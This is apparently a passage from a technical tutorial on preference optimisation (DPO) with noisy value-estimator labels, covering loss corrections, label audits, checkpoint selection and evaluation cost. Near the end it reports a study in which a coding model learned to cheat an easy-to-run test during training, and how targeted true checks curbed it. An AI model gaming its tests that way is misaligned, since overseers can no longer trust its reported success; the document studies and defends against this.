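*Label smoothing* treats a share ε of the labels as flipped. It replaces the hard label of 1 with 1 − ε:

$$\mathcal L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative with respect to the margin $d$ is $\sigma(d)-(1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss now has a finite minimum, at

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

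With ε at 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.2. If β is 1, the difference in log-ratios settles at 2.2, and the odds of the chosen action against the rejected one rise by a factor of 9. If β is 0.1, the difference settles at 22 and the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is hardly a limit at all. The last column below shows the effect in the mug game, where the ideal probability of A at β = 0.1 is 0.83:

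| ε | Rise in odds, β = 1 | Rise in odds, β = 0.1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.5 billion | Almost 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 million | 0.999999 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 58 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 0.83 |

Smoothing reproduces the ideal policy only when ε is near 0.45, because a gap of 0.2 gives a soft label of 0.55. A pair with a different gap would need a different ε.

PAO-DP, Zhang and colleagues' method for recorded data, uses this loss with β set to 0.1. Its label errors come from a real critic rather than being added artificially. On one large AntMaze task, results improved steadily as the assumed flip rate rose from 0 to 0.4. On a Kitchen task, where the critic was probably more accurate, changing the rate made little difference.

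The maze results also suggest that smoothing limited the damage from the winner's curse by weakening the policy's preference for the highest-scoring sample. Without smoothing, pairing the logged action with the highest-scoring of ten samples gave worse results than pairing it with the middle or lowest, the opposite of the Kitchen result. At a smoothing rate of 0.4, the three choices performed about equally well.

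Smaller updates could explain part of the gain, however. Smoothing at rate ε cuts the initial gradient on the margin from 0.5 to 0.5 − ε, so at a rate of 0.4 it starts at a fifth of its usual size. The published settings give a smoothing rate of 0.5 for one medium-sized maze, where PAO-DP averaged 83.0 and weighted regression 82.3. At 0.5 the loss is the same whichever action is labelled the winner, so unless that value is a misprint, the direction of the critic's labels contributed nothing to the score.

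Smoothing never changes which action the policy learns to prefer. If the critic overrates the shelf in every state, the policy still learns to prefer the shelf, but less strongly than it would without smoothing.

### Undoing flips at a known rate

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, tries to recover the policy that correct labels would have produced. Writing $\ell(d)=-\log\sigma(d)$, its loss is

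$$\mathcal L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Label smoothing can be modified to correct for flipped labels by subtracting the $\ell(-d)$ term instead of adding it and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$, which gives the loss $\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Suppose each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, and let $d$ now be the margin under the correct label. Averaged over the flips, the $\ell(-d)$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(d)$ is $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)=1$. The expected loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels.

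Correcting the DPO loss for a label flip rate ε increases its variance. At ε = 0.2, the loss on each label as given has weight 4/3, and the loss on the reversed label is subtracted with weight 1/3. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 3 and 2, so a chance imbalance in the flips has a much larger effect. In expectation, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on correct hard labels, so it also has no finite optimum.

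An estimator's errors break the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but the errors are uneven: 5% in most states, and 80% in the fifth of states where the agent could open a fridge that the estimator overrates. A developer who measures the overall rate correctly would set ε to 0.2. In a group of similar states with error rate η, the expected loss then pushes the policy's implied probability that the better action wins towards

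$$\frac{1-\eta-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the fridge states this is (1 − 0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0, so training pushes the policy towards the fridge without limit. Ordinary DPO would have stopped at 0.2, which is still wrong but much less extreme. When most labels are wrong, the correction treats the few correct labels as the flipped ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO that is less sensitive to the assumed rate. With $a=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, it is

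$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{d}+a}{e^{d}+1}$$

Its push fades when the label strongly contradicts the policy. With ε at 0.2 and a margin of −5, the push is 0.02, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too high a rate still leads to the right optimum. They extend this to rates that differ between pairs, provided that the assumed rate is at least as high as the worst pair's and below one half. No such rate exists for the fridge states. The fading push also means that a correct label has little influence when the policy is confidently wrong.

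### Keeping the gap, or fixing a target

Soft labels based on the estimator's gap avoid a single error rate for every pair, though a confident mistake still produces a confident label.

A developer who doesn't fully trust the soft labels can make them more cautious. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, take a soft label $q$ and train on the least favourable label within a set distance of it. For a setting ρ, that label is

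$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

kept between 0 and 1, with the sign that most contradicts the policy's current preference. Suppose ρ is 0.04 and the label for the shelf is 0.55. If the policy has moved towards the shelf, the loss uses 0.45. If it has moved towards the cabinet, the loss uses 0.65. Both push the policy back, so the pair ends at its original balance, as with a tie. A clearer label of 0.88 falls only to about 0.81, so the policy still learns from it.

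The adjustment disappears when $q$ is 0 or 1, so hard labels get no protection. The test noise also suited the method. Kim and colleagues simulated random switching by mixing each label with its opposite. At a 20% switching rate, a label of 0.90 becomes 0.74, so the noise makes the label less certain. But when an estimator grossly overrates an action, the label moves closer to 1 and the adjustment shrinks.

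IPO gives every pair the same finite target. In the form that Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\big(d-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, the difference in log-ratios therefore settles at 5, far below the 22 that smoothing allows at ε = 0.1. In the mug game, this gives A a probability of 0.99. If a share η of similar pairs has flipped labels, the best margin is 0.5 − η, so random errors weaken the preference but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong.

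IPO limits how far the margin should go, but not the size of each update. At a margin of −5, the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin is −11, while DPO's can never exceed 1 in size. A wrong label that strongly contradicts the policy can therefore have more influence than it would under DPO. IPO's fixed target, like a hard label, does not depend on the size of the estimator's gap. A squared loss can use the gap as the target, as Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's does, but then errors in the size of the gap affect training again.

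### Dropping or down-weighting suspect pairs

Another approach is to reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. Requiring a minimum score gap removes pairs with nearly equal scores, but a pair in which one action's score is grossly inflated will easily pass. Finding such errors takes a signal other than the score.

The policy's own preferences are one such signal. Wu and colleagues' Dr.DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels match those preferences. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, instead train a small network to set the weights from the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards. To train it without clean labels, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy keeps the same preference when the wording changes.

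With 20% of labels flipped in a summarisation dataset, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On a dialogue dataset with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely separated correct pairs from flipped ones. A fixed weight of $\sigma(d)$, which needs no extra network, matched the learned weights in two of six tests and did worse in the other four.

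Checking whether the policy's preferences stay the same when the goal is reworded is a weak test for the value function's mistakes. If the policy has learned from many wrong labels to open the fridge, it will probably prefer that action however the goal is phrased.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compare each pair with the rest of its training batch. If $g_j$ is the gradient from pair $j$ in a batch of $b$ pairs, they compute

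$$\frac{1}{b-1}\sum_{i\ne j} g_i^{\top}g_j$$

and drop the pair if the result is negative, which means that it pulls the policy's parameters against the average of the others. Leaving out the pair's own gradient matters, because otherwise a pair with a very large gradient can outweigh the disagreement and stay in the batch.

They tested this method with DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using both clean data and data corrupted by mismatching responses and flipping labels. On clean data, the trained model predicted 56.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 56.5% for a model trained after a fixed filter removed 10% of pairs according to the implicit reward. With 40% of the pairs corrupted, the figures were 52.0% and 48.6%. The method's advantage over the fixed filter grew with the corruption, but at 40% its model was only just above chance.

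The method explicitly assumes that most of each batch points in a useful direction. In the earlier example, 200 candidates per state made the overrated fridge the chosen action in 87% of pairs. Those pairs would agree with one another, so the filter would tend to remove the few pairs that contradicted them.

### Results on randomly flipped labels

Two of these studies compared several remedies on human preferences about dialogue, with extra labels flipped at random. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used GPT-5 to compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-5.1 to compare each method with ordinary DPO. In the table, a lead is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, in percentage points.

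| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped | Lead over DPO, 20% flipped | Lead over DPO, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | −34 | −11 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | +25 | +22 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | +40 | +24 |
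| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | – | – |
| Learned weights | – | – | – | +45 | +24 |

Robust DPO and the reweighting methods beat ordinary DPO in both studies. Robust DPO is designed to correct random flips, so its success here is little evidence that it can handle clustered errors. Label smoothing made almost no difference in one study and did worse than DPO in the other. Labels that conflict at random already keep the margin finite, and smoothing shrinks it further without correcting for the flips.

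The results for IPO conflict. Tuning may account for some of the difference, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method and IPO's target depends directly on β. The studies also used different base models, and Qu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for one pass through the data.

Some of the gains may have little to do with noise. On the summarisation data with no added label flips, UDPO beat the starting model in 86.3% of comparisons, while DPO beat it in 72.2%. The original human labels may already have contained many errors, or the alternative losses may be better at preventing over-optimisation.

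Im and Li explain mathematically why random flips can be so harmless. They assume that the examples form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, and study training that stops while the loss is still close to its initial value. With $N$ pairs, they prove that the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero up to a flip rate of

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

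where γ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. More data brings the tolerable rate closer to one half. They obtain a similar result for labels that go wrong mainly when two answers have similar rewards, which resembles an estimator's mistakes on near-ties. In both cases each error is a separate random draw, so neither covers an estimator that overrates the same action again and again.

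PAO-DP's maze experiment is the only one described here that tested one of these loss corrections on a critic's own mistakes, and its results favoured label smoothing, one of the weakest methods in the table. The experiment covers too few tasks to recommend smoothing in general, but it suggests that developers shouldn't choose a remedy for value-based labels based on how it ranks on randomly flipped labels.

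### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar actions

Pessimistic methods act before the labels exist, by reducing the scores of actions that the estimator knows little about. Conservative Q-learning does this during the estimator's training, with an extra term in the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting lower bound "non-pointwise", meaning that it doesn't apply to each action separately. Estimates that are safely low on average can still rank two actions in the wrong order, which makes a hard label wrong because it records only that order.

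A developer can also leave the estimator alone and subtract a penalty for uncertainty afterwards:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The difficulty is in measuring $u$. Disagreement within an ensemble is one option, but it failed to expose the over-optimisation in Choudhury's run.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The small network reproduces these features badly for unusual answers, so its squared error serves as $u$. The method requires prompts and sampled answers but no preference labels.

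They tested this on best-of-N selection, with a 3-billion-parameter language model answering GSM8K problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512. A penalty based on the features of a random network worked much less well, and its best accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9%. Making the small network more powerful didn't help, because it then reproduced unusual answers too accurately to flag them.

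The penalty also helped on tasks that the small network hadn't trained on, but using the reward model there was worse than ignoring it. Changing λ can't make a bad reward model informative. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7% for the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%.

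Familiarity is also different from correctness. In one published example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had ignored the required format, which may be why the penalty lowered its rank. An answer with the usual format and a subtle mistake would look familiar, so the penalty could miss it.

These experiments chose answers at run time and didn't train a policy. For preference pairs, only the difference between the two penalties matters. Suppose the estimator scores the fridge at 0.9 and the shelf at 0.7, with penalties of 0.3 and 0.05. The adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.65, so the shelf becomes the chosen action and the fridge the rejected one. This fixes the label if the fridge is overrated. But if the fridge is a good action that the agent has rarely tried, DPO makes it even rarer, leaving less data about it to train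 the next estimator.

A safer rule is to keep a pair only if the winner still wins when its own score is lowered and its rival's is raised:

$$Q(s,a^+)-\lambda u(s,a^+)>Q(s,a^-)+\lambda u(s,a^-)$$

Here the fridge's lower score of 0.6 is below the shelf's upper score of 0.75, and the shelf's lower score of 0.65 is below the fridge's upper score of 1.2, so the developer drops the pair. The rule discards some data but doesn't treat lack of evidence as evidence that an action is bad. It still misses errors on familiar actions, such as when a robot's critic gives credit to poor movements because a person usually steps in afterwards.

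### Limiting drift across rounds

Keeping the reference fixed at the starting policy stops a mistake from compounding over repeated rounds. If β is 0.1 and the estimator wrongly gives an action a lead of 0.2 in three successive rounds, soft labels raise that action's odds 403-fold when the reference moves to the latest policy each time, but only 7.4-fold when it stays fixed. But a fixed reference also limits genuine improvement just as much.

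Model merging is a compromise between these options. In each round, Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build the next reference policy by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_t,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1$$

The odds in the example would rise 39-fold if every policy had equal weight and averaging the parameters also averaged the log-odds. Fu and Xue learn the weights from preference pairs and add a term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

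They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model for three rounds on dialogue. Between rounds, a reward model ranked the current policy's new answers, and the experimenters flipped a share of the resulting labels at random. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the one before DPO:

| Labels flipped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 3 | DPO with merging, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
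| 0% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then fell, while the merged version kept improving. Merging with equal weights gave 63.7% in the third round, so learning the weights accounted for about half of merging's gain. Merging also added seven points when no labels were flipped, so it seems to help with over-optimisation or instability in general. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from resisting wrong labels.

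Within a round, a developer who uses hard labels has to rely on stopping early rather than on a large β. A network usually learns patterns that many pairs share before it memorises individual exceptions, so stopping early limits the influence of scattered mistakes. But a consistent mistake is also a shared pattern, so the policy may learn it quickly. Stopping early can also preserve damage that later training would undo, as it would have done at the low point of Choudhury's noisy run.

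Merging isn't enough in the 70% row, where most labels are wrong. Three rounds with merging left the model worse than it was before DPO. The merging weights can't correct this, because they come from preference pairs with the same kind of errors. A similar problem arises with a value estimator when it overrates an action in every round. Slowing the policy's drift then mainly allows time for new games to reveal the mistake and for the developer to refit the estimator.

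## Checking the labels and the trained policy

Before running DPO, a developer can measure how often the estimator's labels are correct. The direct way is to draw a random sample of pairs, return to each pair's shared state, play many games after each action, and compare the two actions' success rates. The sample should come from the pairs training will use, after any filtering by score gap, and from tasks the estimator did not train on.

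If a share $p$ of the labels is right, a sample of $n$ pairs gives a 95% interval of about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, a sample of about 250 pairs gives an interval of ±5 percentage points, and halving that interval takes about 1,000 pairs. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same game share most of their circumstances, so it is better to draw one pair per game.

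After each action, play should continue under the policy whose values the estimator predicts. In his maze experiments, Singh restored each state exactly and reused the same random numbers after each critic's chosen action, so that luck affecting both actions equally cancelled out of the difference. With 102 states and five runs per action, the 95% intervals were at most ±0.006 in one maze but about ±0.026 in another, too wide to detect the gain of 0.012 that he had seen in the first. Developers can run a small pilot to find out whether their own intervals are narrow enough to detect the gain they are looking for.

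### How rollout noise distorts the audit

The game results used as ground truth are noisy too. With eight games per action and true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the worse action wins more games in 31% of the pairs that don't tie. An estimator that is right on 80% of such pairs would match the game results on only 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 61% of them, well below its true accuracy.

Choosing the winner of each pair separately can take a very large number of runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a cautious rule that picks a winner only when chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. When the true gap between the two actions was 0.40, the rule picked a winner in 97.9% of cases with 128 runs per action. When the gap was 0.06, it did so in fewer than 0.1% of cases, even with 512 runs per action.

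The average true gain, meaning success after the chosen action minus success after the rejected one, is easier to measure because noise in single pairs averages out and doesn't bias the result. In the example, the gain is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Playing eight games per action for 250 pairs, 4,000 games in all, measures it to within about 0.03.

The record also needs to include raw success rates. Xu and colleagues prove that actions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of winners as actions with rates of 0.2 and 0.1. In one of their tests, repeated runs agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, but the selected actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. This happened because every agreement was a tie between actions that had all failed. They also found that mixing up which state each run came from changed 8% to 13% of their conclusions.

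### Costly mistakes and large gaps

A few large labelling errors can lose more value than many small ones, so the audit should also record the value lost on each wrong pair. A pair can look wrong partly because the chosen action's runs went badly by chance, so the same runs would overestimate the loss. Using half the runs to identify wrong pairs and the other half to measure the loss avoids this.

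The pairs with the largest estimated gaps need a separate sample. If 1% of pairs contain a grossly overrated action, a random sample of 250 contains two or three on average, and none 8% of the time. These pairs tend to have the largest gaps, so they pass any minimum-gap filter. Drawing another 100 pairs from the top few percent makes such errors much easier to find. If all 100 labels are right, the error rate in that group is probably below 3%. The two samples should be reported separately, because pooling them would give the large-gap pairs too much weight.

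The audit can also test whether a minimum gap is useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, trained a value model to compare an agent's possible next tool calls. On held-out pairs, they measured how often it ranked the two calls correctly, how far its predicted gap was from the observed one, and how well large predicted gaps identified the pairs with large real differences. On one benchmark, a model trained only to predict each call's value scored 0.51 on the last measure, where 0.5 is chance, so a minimum-gap filter would have been almost useless with it. Adding a loss on the gap, together with two smaller terms, raised the score to 0.78.

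### When nobody can restore the state

It may not be possible to return a live website or a software container to the same state. In that case, an expert can compare the two actions without seeing the scores or the label. A second expert can judge part of the same sample to show how often experts disagree.

Expert review catches gross errors, but an expert judges which action a sensible player should take, whereas the label predicts how this particular agent will fare. The agent's own preferences are also an unreliable guide to how it will fare. In a pilot study for *Choosing Before Acting*, the tool that the agent's model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of decision points.

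### Signals to track during training

No single measurement shows whether training is going well:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True task success | Whether the policy is improving | Small changes, unless there are many test games |
| Estimated value of the policy's actions | Whether the policy is moving towards actions the estimator favours | Whether those actions are good |
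| Distance from the reference policy | How far the policy has moved from the behaviour the estimator learned from | Whether the move was an improvement |
| Log-ratio of the chosen action | Whether training makes preferred actions more likely | Whether the labels are right |
| Log-ratio of the rejected action | Whether the margin grows mainly by suppressing actions | Which actions gain the lost probability |

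The warning sign is estimated value that keeps rising while true success stalls or falls, as in Choudhury's longer run. Choudhury left open how to detect this reliably without measuring success. For a meaningful comparison, the developer should use the same estimator and held-out states throughout, because scores from two estimators may be on different scales.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) quantifies the comparison as the correlation between estimated and true reward over a recent window of training. The correlation should be near 1 in a healthy run and drift towards zero or below when the two rewards stop moving together. However, it also falls towards zero when both curves level off and only noise remains, so a developer should also look at the curves.

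Success rates are noisy. With 134 test games, the 95% interval around a success rate of 80% is about ±7 points. They can also be slow to reveal a problem. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning runs in which the number of turns per attempt jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb, it treats more than one and a half times the usual number of turns as a warning. Recording the number of actions per game takes no extra work, though the right threshold will differ between agents.

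To measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, the developer samples actions from the trained policy and averages their log-ratios, which estimates the KL divergence. This helps when comparing remedies for wrong labels, since a remedy may look better only because it moved the policy less. If so, ordinary DPO with fewer updates should do about as well at the same KL divergence.

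The two log-ratios belong on separate curves because their difference, the margin, can grow while both fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers both dropped sharply after DPO, on both training and test data. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a falling chosen log-ratio can be part of learning rather than a fault when a preference favours many different answers, since probability then has to spread out from the few answers that were already likely.

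With value-based labels, the chosen action may be better than its rival but worse than a third action, in which case the ideal policy may make it less likely than the reference policy does. The chosen log-ratio is therefore most informative when the chosen action is the best of several candidates. It also has an upper limit. If the reference policy gives the chosen action a probability of 0.9, its log-ratio can't exceed 0.11, while the rejected action's can fall without limit.

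### Choosing a checkpoint

The best way to choose a checkpoint is by its true success on a separate set of development tasks. Validation loss is a poor substitute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of language model with many combinations of learning rate and β. They found a rank correlation of only 0.10 to 0.18 between lower validation loss and better benchmark results. The worst settings left the 4-billion-parameter model worse than it was before DPO.

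Their results also suggest that a developer can save money by trying many settings briefly and finishing only the promising ones, because partial runs ranked the settings usefully after 20% to 30% of training. Good settings did not transfer reliably to other model sizes or preference datasets, so a new set of value-based pairs probably needs its own search.

A simple stopping rule is to end training after true performance falls twice in a row and keep the best checkpoint. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated training jobs in *EvalStop*. It caught 99% of over-optimising runs and stopped only 1.5% of healthy ones, whereas a rule based on the training loss levelling off caught 38% of over-optimising runs. However, they built the rise and fall in performance into the simulated curves, and none of their simulated DPO jobs declined, so the result mainly shows that the rule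 works despite noise.

The best checkpoint's score will be too high, because its lead is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each plays its own 134 games, the best will score about 85%. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on new tasks.

### Sixteen configurations of a tool-calling agent

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared training signals with true success for a multi-step agent. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, handled 375 customer-service tasks in the benchmark tau2-bench. It talked to a simulated user and called tools to look up or change records, and the benchmark scored the final result.

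Tang built the preference pairs without a value estimator. For each task with both a successful and a failed attempt, Tang looked for a point where the two attempts had reached a similar state but the next actions differed. Tang then labelled the successful attempt's action as chosen and the failed attempt's action as rejected. Such a label can be wrong, because the failure may have come from a later mistake.

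Tang therefore used the benchmark's annotations of correct actions to remove pairs in which the successful attempt had made an error before the split or the rejected action was correct. This discarded 26% of candidate pairs in the airline tasks, 57% in retail, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking, leaving 161 pairs overall. The spread is a good reason to audit each type of task separately, although these figures are not error rates for value-based labels.

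Tang then trained 16 DPO configurations with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps. Three of them show the pattern:

| Configuration | Chosen log-ratio | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Improved in airline, retail and banking |
| β = 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking reward collapsed to 0.01 |
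| β = 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost earlier skills in airline and retail |

The configuration with the largest margin and highest accuracy was the most damaging. Even in the best configuration, almost all of the margin came from making rejected actions less likely. Across the 16 configurations, Tang found the sign of the chosen log-ratio more useful for picking a checkpoint than either margin or accuracy. However, the negative chosen log-ratios in the table come from the longer runs, so the sign may partly reflect how far training had gone.

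The gain from DPO was small. A planning system that guided the agent's choice of tools raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO then raised it to 0.355, or about six more tasks out of 375. After DPO, the agent did better on 40 airline and retail tasks and worse on 25. In telecom, about half of the attempts ran out of steps before the agent changed any record, and training on the pairs did little to correct this. An earlier version, trained without the planning system's prompt but deployed with it, lowered the reward from 0.349 to 0.296. A developer should therefore also check that training and deployment use the same prompt.

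Tang used the same tasks to build the pairs, choose the configuration and report the results. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on new tasks, and the chosen configuration's score is probably partly due to luck.

### Testing the finished policy

The final test needs tasks that were not used to train the estimator, train the policy or choose the checkpoint. It should also use an outcome measure that the estimator did not learn from. If the estimator learned from an AI judge's ratings, the test should check what actually happened in the task. In the mug game, it should check whether the mug is hot, even if the training reward did not depend on this.

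The developer should audit the labels again in states that the new policy reaches, using the new policy to continue play from those states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, makes the same recommendation for learned evaluators. An updated policy can reach states outside the data used to validate the evaluator, even if the evaluator hasn't changed.

Testing a scorer only on samples from the new policy can be misleading, however. In one experiment in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, a mathematics answer counted as a success only if it was correct and in the required format. DPO raised the share of answers in that format from 42% to 98%. The chance that a format scorer ranked a success above a failure then fell from 92% to 51%, although the scorer still recognised format errors 99.5% of the time. Hardly any of the remaining failures involved format, so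 the test no longer measured how well the scorer detected format errors. In another experiment, retraining a scorer on samples from the new policy made it worse at catching the old failures, but keeping examples of those failures prevented this. A second audit should therefore include states and mistakes from earlier rounds.

### When true success is expensive to measure

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $715 to $935 for running one leading model once through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, so testing ten checkpoints would cost $7,000 or more. The paper reduces this cost by stopping an attempt once a small model predicts the outcome with high confidence. On this benchmark, the method saved 26% of the steps, predicted outcomes with 95% accuracy and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The small model was trained on other agents'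 attempts, so it may mispredict outcomes for a policy that DPO has trained to score well on a similar estimator. The method is therefore better suited to comparing checkpoints than to the final test.

A safer method uses a few true outcomes to correct many cheap forecasts. Suppose $f$ is a forecast of success and $y$ the true outcome. With forecasts alone for $N$ tasks, and both forecasts and outcomes for another $n$, *prediction-powered inference* estimates the success rate as

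$$\hat J=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\lambda f_j\big)$$

Suppose λ is 1 and the forecasts average 0.85 over 1,000 tasks. On another 100 randomly chosen tasks, they average 0.84 but the policy succeeds on only 72, so the average forecast is 0.12 too high. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the forecasts are biased.

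How many true outcomes the forecasts save depends on how closely the two correlate. With the best λ and plentiful forecasts, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of true outcomes needed by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.2 by only 4%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used simulated attempts as the forecasts and saved 20% to 25% of real robot trials, but saved none when the simulation differed too much from reality. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the forecaster must not have been trained on the outcomes used for the correction, or the intervals will be too narrow.

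During training, a limited number of true checks can also go where mistakes matter most. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with a policy-gradient method and an easy-to-run test that the model had learned to cheat. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the researchers could run a true check, which took more resources, on some of the answers that passed. Their training method reinforces a false success most strongly when few other answers to the same problem pass. Checking the problems with the fewest passing answers first cut cheating to near zero. Checking problems in random order used about twice as many true checks, and the model still cheated in 36% to 52% of its answers.

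DPO doesn't compare answers in groups like this, so the rule doesn't apply directly. The equivalent would be to check pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy, since DPO gives them the largest updates. Checking these pairs can correct harmful labels, but estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample.
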